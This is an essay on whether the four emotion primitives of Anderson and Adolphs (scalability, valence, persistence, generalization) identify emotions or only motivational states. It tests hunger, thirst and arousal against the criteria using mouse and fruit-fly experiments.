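# Do scalability, valence, persistence and generalization identify emotions or only motivational states?

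## The four criteria and what they were meant to separate

Emotion primitives are features by which a researcher might recognise an emotional state in any animal without knowing what the animal feels. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) names four: scalability, valence, persistence and generalization. Roughly, an emotional state comes in degrees (scalability), is positive or negative (valence), outlasts the event that set it off (persistence), and has many possible causes and many effects (generalization). Experimenters have since used these criteria to argue that mice and fruit flies have emotional states.

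The four criteria may be too broad to identify emotions, because hunger seems to meet them too. If it does, they may identify motivational states in general, which are internal states that direct behaviour towards a class of goals, such as food or safety, and determine how hard the animal works for them. How serious this objection is depends on what Anderson and Adolphs proposed and what they wanted to distinguish.

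### Why feelings and resemblance were not enough

In everyday English, an emotion is something a person feels. In the technical sense, a feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or of some other positive or negative state, and scientists can currently assess feelings only by asking people about them. Anyone who equates emotions with feelings therefore cannot study emotion in a mouse. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, address this problem by separating two kinds of definition. A descriptive definition records how people use a word, and theirs for "emotion" treats the conscious part as central. A prescriptive definition specifies the events that a scientific theory is meant to explain. Anderson and Adolphs offer a prescriptive definition that leaves out conscious experience.

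In an essay for the Simons Foundation that followed their 2018 book *The Neuroscience of Emotion*, Anderson and Adolphs used an analogy to defend leaving feeling out. Most people use "vision" to mean the experience of seeing and "memory" to mean the experience of recollecting, they point out, yet neuroscientists study both in animals without first settling what the animals experience. The analogy is fair, but researchers who don't use feeling to decide which internal states are emotions need some other way to decide.

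Earlier attempts to identify emotions in animals relied on resemblance to humans. Charles Darwin wrote in 1872 that even insects express anger, terror, jealousy and love by stridulation, the rasping sound they make by rubbing body parts together. Anderson and Adolphs complain that he had no consistent test for this beyond his own intuition. Resemblance works fairly well among mammals. Rats and people both freeze under threat, and in both the response depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. But a fly has no amygdala, so Anderson and Adolphs asked whether it has internal states with the features that emotions have in common, instead of asking whether it has fear. Such states need not share an evolutionary origin with any particular human emotion.

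### An emotion as a cause

For Anderson and Adolphs, an emotion is a central state, meaning an internal state of the nervous system that causes several outputs in parallel. A stimulus or a memory triggers this state, which then produces behaviour, bodily changes (such as a faster heartbeat and the release of stress hormones), shifts in attention and memory, and, in humans, a feeling. On this view, these outputs are consequences of the emotion rather than parts of it, and researchers can use them as evidence for it.

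That puts them at odds with William James, whose 1884 view is usually paraphrased as the claim that a person feels afraid because he runs from the bear. They also disagree with most current psychological theories, which treat the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling as components of the emotion. The second dispute is partly about where to draw a boundary, since Anderson and Adolphs accept that behaviour and bodily changes feed back on the state that caused them. Adolphs (2026) argues in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* that the motor neurons that would carry out an escape cannot be part of the fear, because a completely paralysed person can still be afraid. Adolphs and Andler, in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, call the position functionalist because it identifies an emotion by its causes and effects.

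If an emotion is a cause, an experimenter can try to switch it on. Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues did this in Anderson's laboratory and reported the results in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* (2015). They believed theirs was the first study to use the four criteria as evidence of an emotion state in an animal. They engineered mice so that blue light, delivered through a fibre in the brain, made one group of neurons fire. These neurons lie in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that textbooks had described as a relay for emotions that arise elsewhere. When the light made the neurons fire, the mice behaved as if they faced a threat, although none was present.

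### The four criteria one by one

Scalability means that the state comes in degrees, and a higher degree changes how strongly or in what way the animal behaves. An octopus camouflages itself when a threat is distant, and squirts ink and jets away when the threat comes close. In the mouse experiment, very weak light made the animals leave the place where it came on, stronger light made them freeze, and light about five times as strong as the threshold for freezing set off bursts of frantic running and jumping. In two mice with a fibre on each side of the brain, light on one side produced only freezing, while light on both sides produced freezing and then a burst. The comparison is small, but it suggests that the number of active neurons helps determine the degree of the state.

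Valence means that the state is positive or negative. Anderson and Adolphs trace the idea to Darwin's principle of antithesis, according to which opposite emotions produce opposite expressions. The simplest case is movement towards or away from something. The roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, approaches some smells and retreats from others. Another case may be the male fruit fly, which holds out one wing to sing to a female and raises both to threaten a rival. But opposite behaviours don't always indicate opposite values. People open their eyes and nostrils in fear and narrow them in disgust, though both emotions are unpleasant. Kunwar and colleagues called their mice's state negative only in the behavioural sense that it promoted avoidance. Researchers still disagree about whether valence should mean direction of behaviour, reinforcing value or pleasantness.

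A state is persistent if it outlasts the stimulus that triggered it. Flies that receive repeated puffs of air keep moving faster than usual after the puffs stop. When the light went off during freezing, many of the mice began to run around the edge of the cage, and their average speed took about 47 seconds to return to near its starting level.

The fullest example comes from flies under an overhead shadow. Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, passed a shadow repeatedly over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies ran faster and hopped more as the shadows accumulated. Feeding flies left their food, and the more shadows had driven them off, the longer they took to come back. Gibson and colleagues could model this with a leaky integrator, a quantity that builds up with each stimulus and drains away between stimuli.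 In the simplest version the level *x* obeys

*dx/dt* = *s*(*t*) − *x*/τ,

where *s*(*t*) is the input from the shadows and τ sets how slowly the level drains. After the last shadow *x* decays exponentially from its peak *x*₀. If a fly returns to the food once *x* falls below some threshold θ, it waits for a time τ ln(*x*₀/θ), and more shadows mean a higher peak and a longer wait. The same equation yields both degrees and persistence. Anderson and Adolphs had themselves suggested in 2014 that persistence could be a by-product of the way neurons code intensity. An experimenter who finds both features may therefore have found one mechanism, and should hesitate to count them as two independent pieces of evidence. Nor does the model bear on experience. Gibson told Caltech's *Do fruit flies have emotions* that the study could address mechanism and function but not whether flies have feelings.

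Generalization covers three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

One criterion is carry-over, meaning that a state that arises in one situation alters how the animal responds in another. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) trained harnessed honeybees to extend their mouthparts for an odour blend paired with sugar, and to hold back for the reverse blend, which was paired with bitter quinine or weaker sugar. They then shook half the bees for 60 seconds, to imitate a predator digging into the nest, and within five minutes began testing all of them on the two trained blends and three intermediate ones. The 78 shaken bees were less likely than the 69 undisturbed bees to respond to the bad blend and to the intermediate blend most like it. Shaking did not reduce their response to the good blend, so it had not simply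 made them sluggish. However, the effect was largest for a blend the bees had already learned, where a bias in reading ambiguous cues should be weakest, and a bee that holds back may just be inattentive. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test*, provide better evidence for carry-over because their bumblebees had to act however they read the cue. One colour signalled a high reward in one chamber, and another colour signalled a low reward in a different chamber. When shown an in-between colour, physically stressed bees entered the high-reward chamber less often than control bees did.

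Anderson and Adolphs call the convergence of many stimuli on one state "fan-in". A tiger, a bear or a person with a gun can frighten someone. Learning adds to these stimuli. After a tone has come before a shock several times, a rat freezes at the tone alone. Kunwar and colleagues examined fan-in by killing the neurons they had earlier stimulated. Mice without these neurons spent more time close to a caged rat, were slower to learn to freeze at a tone that predicted shock, and behaved less anxiously in three standard tests, but they reacted normally to a looming overhead shadow. The neurons evidently contribute to responses to several kinds of threat but are not needed for at least one.

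"Fan-out" means that one state has many effects. Fear, for example, changes posture, movement, heart rate, hormones and attention at once. In the mice, the light interrupted feeding, mating and fighting, and nearly doubled blood levels of the stress hormone corticosterone.

### How to show that there is a central state

Many simultaneous effects do not prove a common cause inside the animal. A predator might trigger freezing along one pathway and hormone release along another, with no central state linking them. Anderson and Adolphs count something as a central state if perturbing it changes several outputs in a coordinated way. They take this test from research on the fruit fly's circadian clock, the mechanism that keeps its daily rhythms. Mutations in the clock's core genes changed the rhythms of many behavioural and physiological processes together, while mutations that affected a single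 output changed only that output's rhythm.

The mouse neurons pass this test because one intervention altered defensive behaviour, appetite and hormones together. A small cluster of fly neurons that Anderson's group had described shortly before also passes, because its activity raises or lowers several kinds of aggressive behaviour in parallel. Neither result shows where the state is located. Kunwar and colleagues say the persistent state may arise in other regions that the mouse neurons project to.

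The clock also shows that the perturbation test alone cannot identify an emotion. Anderson and Adolphs count the clock as a central state, but nobody considers it an emotion. Perturbation can show that a central state exists, and the four criteria are then needed to determine what kind of state it is.

### The contrast with reflexes

In 2014, Anderson and Adolphs were responding to the idea that an insect is a complicated little robot, a bundle of reflexes linked by feedback loops. A reflex, such as the knee jerk, ties one kind of stimulus to one response. They present persistence and carry-over as key differences between emotional behaviour and reflexes, and add that simple reflexes do not usually have effects as varied as those of emotions. They advise someone who lands on Mars and wonders whether the little green men have emotions to look, "as a starting point", for behaviour with "some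 or all of the core properties", and then to test whether an internal state controls it.

"Some or all" is a loose standard. Paul and Mendl read the proposal more strictly and count a species as capable of emotion, in this broad sense, if it shows all four properties. The difference matters for simple animals such as *C. elegans*, which switches between lasting bouts of roaming and staying put. This satisfies persistence, and a reader who accepts "some" could attribute emotion to the worm on that basis alone.

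The four criteria also differ in how well they exclude reflexes. Adolphs now holds that valence is already present in reflexes, which move an animal towards or away from things, and that emotions inherited it from them. He thinks generalization and scalability begin to distinguish emotions from reflexes. In the escape circuits of crayfish and squid, a few neurons or even a single one trigger a rapid, rigid response. These circuits fire fully or not at all, and they neither respond to many different stimuli nor produce many different behaviours. Bird courtship displays fall in between: the state behind them persists, but it tends to be all-or-none, and specific stimuli set it off. Adolphs calls his list of features provisional, as he and Anderson had called theirs preliminary in the Simons essay. He suspects that exactly where the line falls between such intermediate states and true emotions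 may be a matter of convention.

In their 2014 article, Anderson and Adolphs used valence for a different purpose. They agreed with the common practice in psychology of using valence and intensity to separate emotions from other mental states. Valence helps distinguish emotions from perception or memory, which need not be good or bad for the animal. It is less useful for distinguishing emotions from other states that also push an animal towards some things and away from others.

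### Drives, arousal, moods and affect

Several such states lie between reflexes and emotions, and researchers do not name them consistently. A drive, such as hunger or thirst, is a motivational state that arises from a bodily need. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in mammals, used this need to distinguish motivation from emotion. *On the Abilities of Unconscious Freudian Motivational Drives to Evoke Conscious Emotions* quotes him as saying that in motivation "a bodily need is subserved by a behavior", whereas in emotions no such need is evident. However, motivational states can also occur without a bodily deficit, as when a well-fed animal works for a treat. One standard definition of motivation already includes persistence. The psychologist Dalbir Bindra, quoted in *The dark side of emotion*, described motivation as a label for the "relatively persisting states" that make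 an animal start and keep up actions towards particular goals.

Generalized arousal is a raised level of activity and responsiveness that is not tied to one goal. Researchers often measure it in flies by how much the flies move, and they measured the lasting effect of the air puffs the same way.

Affect is the broad class of positive and negative states, including emotions, moods, pain and the felt side of drives. Many animal researchers prefer the word because it implies less than "emotion", and Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, use "affective state" for positive and negative states in animals whether or not the animals feel them. A mood is an affective state that lasts longer than an emotion, is usually milder and has no specific trigger. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, describe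 it as the accumulated result of recent emotional episodes. The distinction between emotions and other affective states matters for the bee experiments because Adolphs now attributes many decision-making biases to moods or other affective states rather than to emotions proper.

The early work on the four criteria did not distinguish between these terms. Anderson and Adolphs wrote of graded states of "arousal/drive/motivation" when they explained scalability. Kunwar and colleagues, who had found all four features in their mice, called the result an emotion state and, in the next sentence, a state of "apparent threat arousal or defensive motivation".

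## Hunger and thirst tested against the four criteria

Kunwar and colleagues could call one state both an emotion and a defensive motivation because the four criteria don't rule out either name. Hunger shows the problem more clearly, since most people already consider it a drive. It is also convenient to study, because experimenters can produce it by withholding food, or produce much of it in a well-fed mouse by stimulating known neurons.

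### The argument and the ways out of it

The objection runs as follows:

1. If the four criteria suffice to identify emotions, every state that meets all four is an emotion.
2. Hunger meets all four.
3. Hunger is not an emotion.

Therefore the criteria do not suffice.

The first premise only spells out what "suffice" means, so a defender of the criteria can hardly deny it. But the defender can accept the conclusion and reply that it isn't a problem, because the list was only meant as a starting point. The 2014 article gives this reply some support. Anderson and Adolphs thought it likely that the four features evolved independently to serve several functions, and that the brain combines them "in a specific manner" to produce emotion states. On that view, finding one or two of the features in hunger is unsurprising, but finding all four together would be more awkward, because their combination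 is supposed to produce an emotion state.

Another response is to reject the second premise by showing that hunger fails at least one criterion. The remaining option is to reject the third premise and count hunger as an emotion. The neuroanatomist A. D. Craig classifies it this way, calling it a "homeostatic emotion", one that reflects the condition of the body.

In 2014 Anderson and Adolphs leaned towards Craig's option in passing. They used hunger in the fruit fly to illustrate their claim that emotion states change how an animal turns sensation into movement, and noted Craig's label in brackets without arguing for or against it. In 2026, however, Adolphs wrote that he would not consider hunger or thirst an emotion, although the eating and drinking that satisfy them share some features with emotions. One of the framework's two inventors therefore now accepts the third premise and part of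 the second.

Even if the second premise is only partly true, and hunger meets just some of the four criteria, that is a problem for the looser "some or all" standard of 2014. The stricter standard holds unless hunger meets all four, which experiments would have to determine.

### Degrees of hunger

The fly studies that Anderson and Adolphs cited, two papers from 2012, examine how hunger makes flies more sensitive to the taste of sucrose. Marella and colleagues reported that hunger raises the steady firing of certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Inagaki and colleagues found that this dopamine reaches the endings of the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, where it increases the amount of calcium that flows in when the fly tastes sucrose. A steady firing rate can take many values, so the mechanism could support a graded state, but comparing hungry flies with fed ones gives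 only two points on the scale.

Work on mice supplies more of the curve. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, studied AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal goes without food. They used light to make these neurons fire in well-fed mice while there was no food in the cage. Then they turned off the light, gave the mice pellets and measured how much they ate in an hour. Mice that had received no stimulation ate 0.14 grams. A single minute of stimulation raised this to 0.34 grams, and longer stimulation raised it further, up to a plateau at about 30 minutes. By then the mice were eating nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. The average intake *Y* after *t* minutes of stimulation closely followed

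*Y* = *Y*₀ + (*P* − *Y*₀)(1 − e^(−*Kt*)),

where *Y*₀ is the intake without stimulation, *P* is the plateau and *K* sets how quickly intake approaches it.

The leaky integrator that described the flies' response to a passing shadow also describes the build-up of hunger in mice. If its input is a constant *s* and its level starts at zero, the level after a time *t* is *s*τ(1 − e^(−*t*/τ)). The hunger curve has the same form, with *K* in place of 1/τ.

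Thirst is graded too. When experimenters stimulate thirst neurons in mice that have had enough to drink, a higher frequency of stimulation makes the mice drink more and press a lever more often for water. The lever pressing shows that the degree of thirst affects how hard the mice will work, not just how vigorously they lap at a spout.

Hunger and thirst both meet the criterion. None of these results shows a switch to a different behaviour, like the octopus's change from camouflage to flight, but the criterion does not require one.

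### Whether hunger is bad for the animal

An animal may eat because hunger makes food more attractive or because eating relieves something unpleasant, so watching it eat does not reveal the valence of its hunger. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley, Xu and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing the activity of AgRP neurons when no nourishing food was present, then checking which cues the mice came to prefer.

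In one experiment, eight well-fed mice ate calorie-free gels in two flavours, and light activated their AgRP neurons while they ate one of them. Afterwards they liked that flavour less than before. In the reverse experiment, a drug silenced the neurons while mice on a restricted diet ate one of the flavours, and the mice came to prefer that flavour. Hungry mice also came to spend more time on the side of a chamber where they had received the drug, even though they never found food there. Well-fed mice showed no such shift, which suggests that the drug appealed to hungry mice because it removed their hunger, not because it was pleasant in itself.

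When Betley and colleagues activated thirst neurons, the mice learned to avoid the associated cues as well.

The aversion to AgRP activity is mild. Mice avoided a place where entering switched on the light, but only after repeated sessions, and they never learned to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to stop the stimulation. Betley and colleagues contrast this with a strongly aversive stimulus such as a shock. Thirst seems to be more aversive, since *The forebrain thirst circuit* reports that animals can learn an action when it reduces thirst-neuron activity.

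The full title is *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*. In negative reinforcement, an action becomes more frequent because it ends something unpleasant.

A longer experiment suggests that relief matters for hunger as well. Betley and colleagues trained mice to press a lever for pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. Eleven mice then stayed on a restricted diet, while another eleven ate freely but had their AgRP neurons stimulated throughout each test. In the first session the two groups pressed about equally. Over 15 sessions the hungry mice kept pressing, while the stimulated mice slowed until they pressed little more than they did without stimulation. The stimulated mice still ate as much as ever when they didn't have to press for the food, so they had not lost their appetite for it. Betley and colleagues propose that eating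 could not quiet neurons that the stimulation kept active, so the pellets stopped bringing relief and were no longer worth the effort.

Chen and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. Their mice pressed a lever to turn their AgRP neurons *on* for five seconds at a time, but only if they had learned to use the lever with food available. Mice trained without food pressed no more than control animals did. To reconcile the two findings, Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons' activity may well be unpleasant while they are firing and there is no food. After the neurons stop firing, their activity leaves behind a change that makes food more rewarding.

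This would not refute the second premise even if it showed that hunger has no single valence, because the valence criterion does not require one. Activity in hunger and thirst neurons promotes avoidance, which is all that Kunwar and colleagues meant by calling their mice's state negative.

### Effects beyond eating and drinking

Hunger appears to meet the generalization criterion, though a drive might be expected to fail it, because hunger, like fear, affects the whole animal. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* (2015), a review, describes hungry animals as growing and reproducing less, being less sensitive to pain, exploring more and having a stronger hormonal stress response. Injecting the chemical messengers of AgRP neurons into the brain reproduces much of this pattern, including a rise in stress hormones like the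 one in Kunwar and colleagues' mice.

Hunger also interferes with behaviour that has no obvious connection to food. The reply to reviewers for *Need-based prioritization of behavior* cites earlier studies in which intense hunger inhibited a range of functions, including pain perception, anxiety-related behaviour, parental care, threat detection and social interaction.

The effect of hunger on pain is a good test of carry-over, since a lack of food and an injured paw are unrelated problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain*, injected the paws of mice with formalin, an irritant that causes an immediate phase of pain and then a longer-lasting one, and measured how long the animals licked the injury. A 24-hour fast reduced licking only in the second phase, so hunger evidently does not dull all pain.

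Hunger may have a similar effect in people. In *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2014) gave 14 volunteers painful laser pulses, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast. The volunteers initially rated the pain lower when they were hungry, but the difference was temporary. Because the study was small and the effect brief, the argument has to rely mainly on the mouse results.

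More recent work shows why this kind of carry-over cannot separate drives from emotions. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Betley and colleagues recorded from brainstem neurons that keep firing during lasting pain. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, these neurons also integrate information about hunger, thirst and fear, so more urgent needs can reduce the pain signal. If fear suppressing pain counts as generalization, then hunger suppressing it through the same cells should too.

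The most extensive evidence on thirst comes from recordings across the brain. Allen, Chen and colleagues, in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), recorded from about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. The mice smelled one of two odours, and licking a spout earned them water after only one of the two. Each session began with a thirsty mouse and continued after it had drunk its fill and stopped responding.

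In a thirsty mouse, the odour that signalled water triggered activity that spread to every recorded brain region within about 300 milliseconds, well before the first lick. The same odour produced only a brief response in a sated mouse. In 35% of the neurons, the firing rate before the odour arrived also depended on whether the mouse was thirsty or sated.

Allen and colleagues then ran essentially the perturbation test that Anderson and Adolphs recommend for central states. They stimulated thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that had drunk enough. The mice went back to working for water, and activity across the brain returned to the pattern that accompanied natural thirst. This is strong evidence of a central state with many effects inside the brain, but weaker evidence of carry-over, because the mice faced only one task and its reward was water.

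Orozco Ramirez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors*, traced water seeking in thirsty male flies to neurons that carry a particular receptor, and found a role for a single neuron among them. Because water seeking is only one step in what a thirsty fly does, this result doesn't show whether the neuron is part of the thirst state or affects only one of the state's outputs, as the clock mutations disturbed one rhythm and spared the rest.

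### How selective is hunger?

A defender of the criteria might reply that hunger's many effects all serve the single goal of getting food. Some recent findings fit that description. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026) examined how mice release dopamine in response to rewards. AgRP neurons amplified the response to food and suppressed the response to other rewards. They did this indirectly, by reducing the inhibition of dopamine neurons so that food could excite them more. In *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* (2021), mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth did badly in two mazes where they had to remember where food was, but they performed normally in a water maze and learned to fear a cue as well as other mice did.

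The maze results show that AgRP neurons are not needed for learning in general, but not that hunger, when present, has no effect on other kinds of learning. This kind of selectivity is also not unique to drives, since the defensive neurons that Kunwar and colleagues studied were selective in both respects. A state can affect many parts of an animal's life and still direct them all toward one end.

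The reply is stronger when applied to the causes of hunger, because fan-in requires many stimuli and hunger seems to have only one, a shortage of energy. But the shortage does not act on the brain as a single stimulus. According to Chen and colleagues, AgRP neurons respond to several hormones, including leptin and ghrelin, and are quieted by the sight and smell of food and by learned signs that food is coming. Thirst works similarly. Allen and colleagues explain that some cells respond to the concentration of the blood and to the hormone angiotensin, and that a region of the hypothalamus combines their signals before passing them on.

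Whether these signals count as "many stimuli" depends on how they are grouped. They could count as a single cause because they all concern the body's supply of energy or water, but a tiger, a bear and a person with a gun could also count as a single cause because they are all dangers. Grouping the causes of hunger by the need they indicate, while counting the causes of fear one by one, assumes the distinction that the count was meant to find.

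Fear and hunger differ more substantially in learning. A neutral cue can come to frighten a rat, but it is less clear that one can make a sated animal hungry. Chen and colleagues came close to showing this. Mice that ate unfamiliar pellets after AgRP stimulation in a single session kept overeating those pellets on later days without stimulation. A night of free access to the pellets ended the overeating. However, Chen and colleagues interpret this as a learned attraction to one food, which is not the same as hunger. Of the four criteria, hunger meets generalization least completely, because of fan-in.

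### Does a drive outlast its cause?

Persistence is the hardest criterion for the second premise. Hunger can last all day, but so can the lack of food. A thermometer that reads high throughout a hot afternoon doesn't show persistence in any interesting sense, because it only tracks the temperature. On this argument, a drive lasts only as long as the need behind it, whereas fear can continue after the predator has gone. If so, hunger never outlasts its stimulus and fails the criterion.

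To test this, an experimenter has to separate the state from the need. Chen and colleagues did so in the experiment that produced the curve of intake against stimulation. They wanted to explain how AgRP neurons could make a hungry mouse eat, since these neurons fall silent within seconds when the mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. They suspected that the neurons leave behind a signal that persists after they fall silent.

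The mice had eaten freely and were not short of energy, and the stimulating light was already off when food arrived, yet they ate voraciously. They also worked for food after an hour of stimulation, pressing a lever that delivered pellets 223 times on average, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing. A 30-minute pause between stimulation and food reduced their eating only modestly.

In the simplest leaky integrator, the signal builds and decays with the same time constant. Stimulation took about 30 minutes to reach its full effect, so a pause of the same length should have removed most of the signal. It did not, so the signal probably decays more slowly than it builds, unless the amount eaten is a poor guide to its level. Either way, hunger in these mice outlasted the activity that caused it by far longer than running did in Kunwar and colleagues' mice.

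One possible weakness in this evidence is that the AgRP neurons might have kept firing after the light went off, in which case the effect of stimulation did not outlast their activity. Chen and colleagues did not record from the neurons during their own experiment. However, they cite earlier recordings in which 31 of 33 neurons returned to their normal firing rate as soon as a shorter stimulation ended, and the other two did so within two minutes. The appearance of food would also have quieted any neurons that were still active.

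The more serious worry is that the hunger was artificial. In an ordinary meal, the neurons fall silent while the body is still short of energy, so such meals do not show that hunger outlasts need. Evidence from natural hunger is limited. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, mice that had fasted for a day still showed reduced pain after two hours of eating, but this may not be lingering hunger, because Lee and colleagues attribute the effects of fasting and of refeeding to different brain mechanisms. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) studied mice that were both hungry and thirsty, and found that their choices between food and water were persistent as well as partly random. This suggests that a mouse does not simply follow whichever need is greater at each moment. However, both needs were still present, so the persistence may be a property of the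 choice rather than of either drive.

Natural hunger has therefore not clearly met the persistence criterion. But the defensive state in Kunwar and colleagues' mice was also induced artificially, and anyone who accepts its persistence as evidence of an emotion has to accept the same kind of evidence that hunger is one.

Chen and colleagues got a different result for thirst when they repeated their experiment on four mice, stimulating thirst neurons in another part of the brain. When water was present, stimulation made the mice drink at once, with about 508 licks against 3 in the control condition. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on how much they drank. The drive lasted only as long as the signal of need, as predicted in the reply.

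This is a small experiment on one group of neurons, and even if the result holds up, it does little to defend the criteria. The objection needs only one counterexample, and hunger can be that counterexample even if thirst is not. Worse, persistence would then separate hunger from thirst, which no theory of emotion gives a reason to do.

The other half of the reply is that a drive ends when the need is met. This may be a real difference between hunger and fear, although an animal that reaches its burrow has also, in a sense, met the need behind its fear. But persistence concerns only whether a state outlasts its trigger, not what ends it. Excluding hunger because eating ends it therefore adds a fifth criterion, which resembles Panksepp's test of bodily need.

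## Arousal and startle as a second kind of counterexample

Panksepp's test of bodily need would exclude hunger from the emotions, but not generalized arousal. A loud noise or an encounter with a mate can make an animal alert and restless even when it has enough food and water.

Hunger is a problem for the four criteria because it seems to meet all of them. Arousal seems to meet only three: it comes in degrees, outlasts its causes and affects many kinds of behaviour. It may have no valence, since an animal can be as aroused by something good as by something bad. If so, the strict standard correctly excludes arousal, but only because it requires valence. An experiment that establishes the other three features firmly and valence only weakly may therefore have found only arousal.

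### One arousal or several

The usual definition of generalized arousal comes from the neurobiologist Donald Pfaff. Under his definition, quoted in *Defining the Construct of Synthetic Androgen Intoxication*, an animal is more aroused when it is more alert to sensory stimuli "of all sorts", moves more and reacts more emotionally. Because the definition includes emotional reactivity, arousal is hard to contrast with emotion. Pfaff, Ribeiro and colleagues (2008), in *Concepts and Mechanisms of Generalized Central Nervous System Arousal*, accept this overlap and treat arousal as a primitive function underlying all motivated behaviour and emotional expression. Many psychologists likewise treat arousal and valence as the two dimensions of core affect. If arousal is a component of emotion, researchers should expect to find it in a fly whether or not the fly has emotions.

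Pfaff also allows for specific kinds of arousal. Pfaff and Fisher, in *Generalized Brain Arousal Mechanisms and Other Biological, Environmental, and Psychological Mechanisms*, combine them with the general kind in an equation. Its general form is

*A* = *F*(*G*, *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ),

where *A* is the animal's overall arousal, *G* is generalized arousal and each *S* is a specific kind, such as sexual arousal. The specific kinds can interact, so a change in sexual arousal might strengthen or weaken the response to pain.

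Pfaff's group used principal components analysis, a method that finds a few underlying factors in many measurements, to look for *G* in mice. According to Rockefeller University's *Researchers close in on scientific definition of arousal*, a general factor accounted for about a third of the data on the animals' senses, movement and emotional reactivity. This doesn't prove that there is one arousal system, because several separate systems that usually become active together would also produce a general factor.

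In 2014 Anderson and Adolphs left open whether the arousal in an emotion is generic or specific to one behavioural system, such as feeding, sex or defence. Research on sex supports both possibilities. *Sex, Drugs, and the Medial Amygdala* reports that drugs acting like noradrenaline or dopamine, two chemical messengers involved in general alertness, increase sexual behaviour in female rats. Flies have a more specialised mechanism. Briefly activating a male's P1 neurons with light can make him sing to females for minutes, and *Drosulfakinin signaling in fruitless circuitry antagonizes P1 neurons to regulate sexual arousal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) identifies a chemical signal that opposes these neurons.

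Whether a state is specific to defence or is generic arousal matters for the criteria. A state specific to defence favours some actions over others, such as escaping over feeding, whereas generic arousal only makes an animal do more of whatever it was inclined to do.

### Flies after puffs of air

The air-puff experiment that Anderson and Adolphs used to illustrate persistence began as a study of arousal. In *Two Different Forms of Arousal in Drosophila Are Oppositely Regulated*, Lebestky, Chang and colleagues (2009) blew air through tubes of flies and recorded how fast and how far the flies moved and how long they took to settle.

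A supplementary experiment gives the best evidence of a lasting state. Lebestky and colleagues gave flies six puffs, let them settle for 10 minutes and then released an odour into the tubes for five seconds. By then the flies were moving no faster than flies that had received no puffs, but when the odour arrived they reached a higher top speed and travelled further. The puffs therefore had an effect that outlasted the hyperactivity and carried over from a mechanical stimulus to a smell.

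That is evidence of persistence and generalization, but Pfaff's definition also predicts it for an aroused animal. Anderson and Adolphs call the puffs noxious, which describes the stimulus, not the state that follows it. Running faster when an odour arrives is neither approach nor retreat, so it doesn't show that state's valence.

The carry-over may not require a state that affects the whole animal. In fish, a sound that causes a startle also strengthens the startle to a looming shape, possibly because signals from the two senses converge on the same neurons. Convergence alone cannot explain carry-over across a 10-minute gap, but a startle pathway that stayed unusually excitable could.

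The same study gives a reason to doubt that arousal is a single quantity. Lebestky and colleagues examined flies with mutations affecting DopR, a dopamine receptor. In one test, with 36 tubes of flies per strain, a mutation that reduced the receptor gene's activity by about 80% left resting speed unchanged but strengthened the reaction to a single weak puff. That suggests more arousal, but DopR mutants also slept more than normal flies, which suggests less. Cocaine had the reverse effects in normal flies, reducing sleep but helping them settle sooner after the puffs. Restoring the receptor in one part of the mutants' brains corrected the overreaction but not the extra sleep.

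Caltech announced the findings under the heading of "emotion-like behaviors", although the study itself had measured arousal.

### Why "defensive arousal" and not fear

The shadow experiment six years later came closer to measuring valence. Gibson and colleagues tested whether flies' responses to an overhead shadow were pure reflexes or expressed an underlying emotion state. The flies ran, hopped and occasionally froze. They reacted more strongly when the shadows came more often, and hungry flies that left their food stayed away for several seconds. According to Anderson, the state could influence behaviour for minutes after the threat had passed.

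Gibson and colleagues named this state "defensive arousal". "Defensive" fits the freezing and the flight from food, and "arousal" fits the lasting rise in activity. They avoided "fear" because they were looking for features common to many emotions, not for a human emotion in a fly, and they called the state only "possibly analogous to fear in mammals".

The evidence for negative valence is that flies left the food. Gibson pointed out to Vice that the flies were starving and wanted to eat, so whatever drove them off must have been unpleasant. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a dog may leave a full bowl when its owner comes home, and an animal too restless to stand still will leave its food whatever made it restless. A longer delay after more shadows fits fear, but it also fits restlessness that takes longer to subside.

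Extra movement doesn't have to be defensive, either. In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, De la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017) put laboratory flies in a circular arena with a caged jumping spider or mantis at its centre. The flies came from stocks that had lived without predators for decades, but they avoided both animals and explored more after seeing them. Measuring only distance walked would not have distinguished this exploration from panic.

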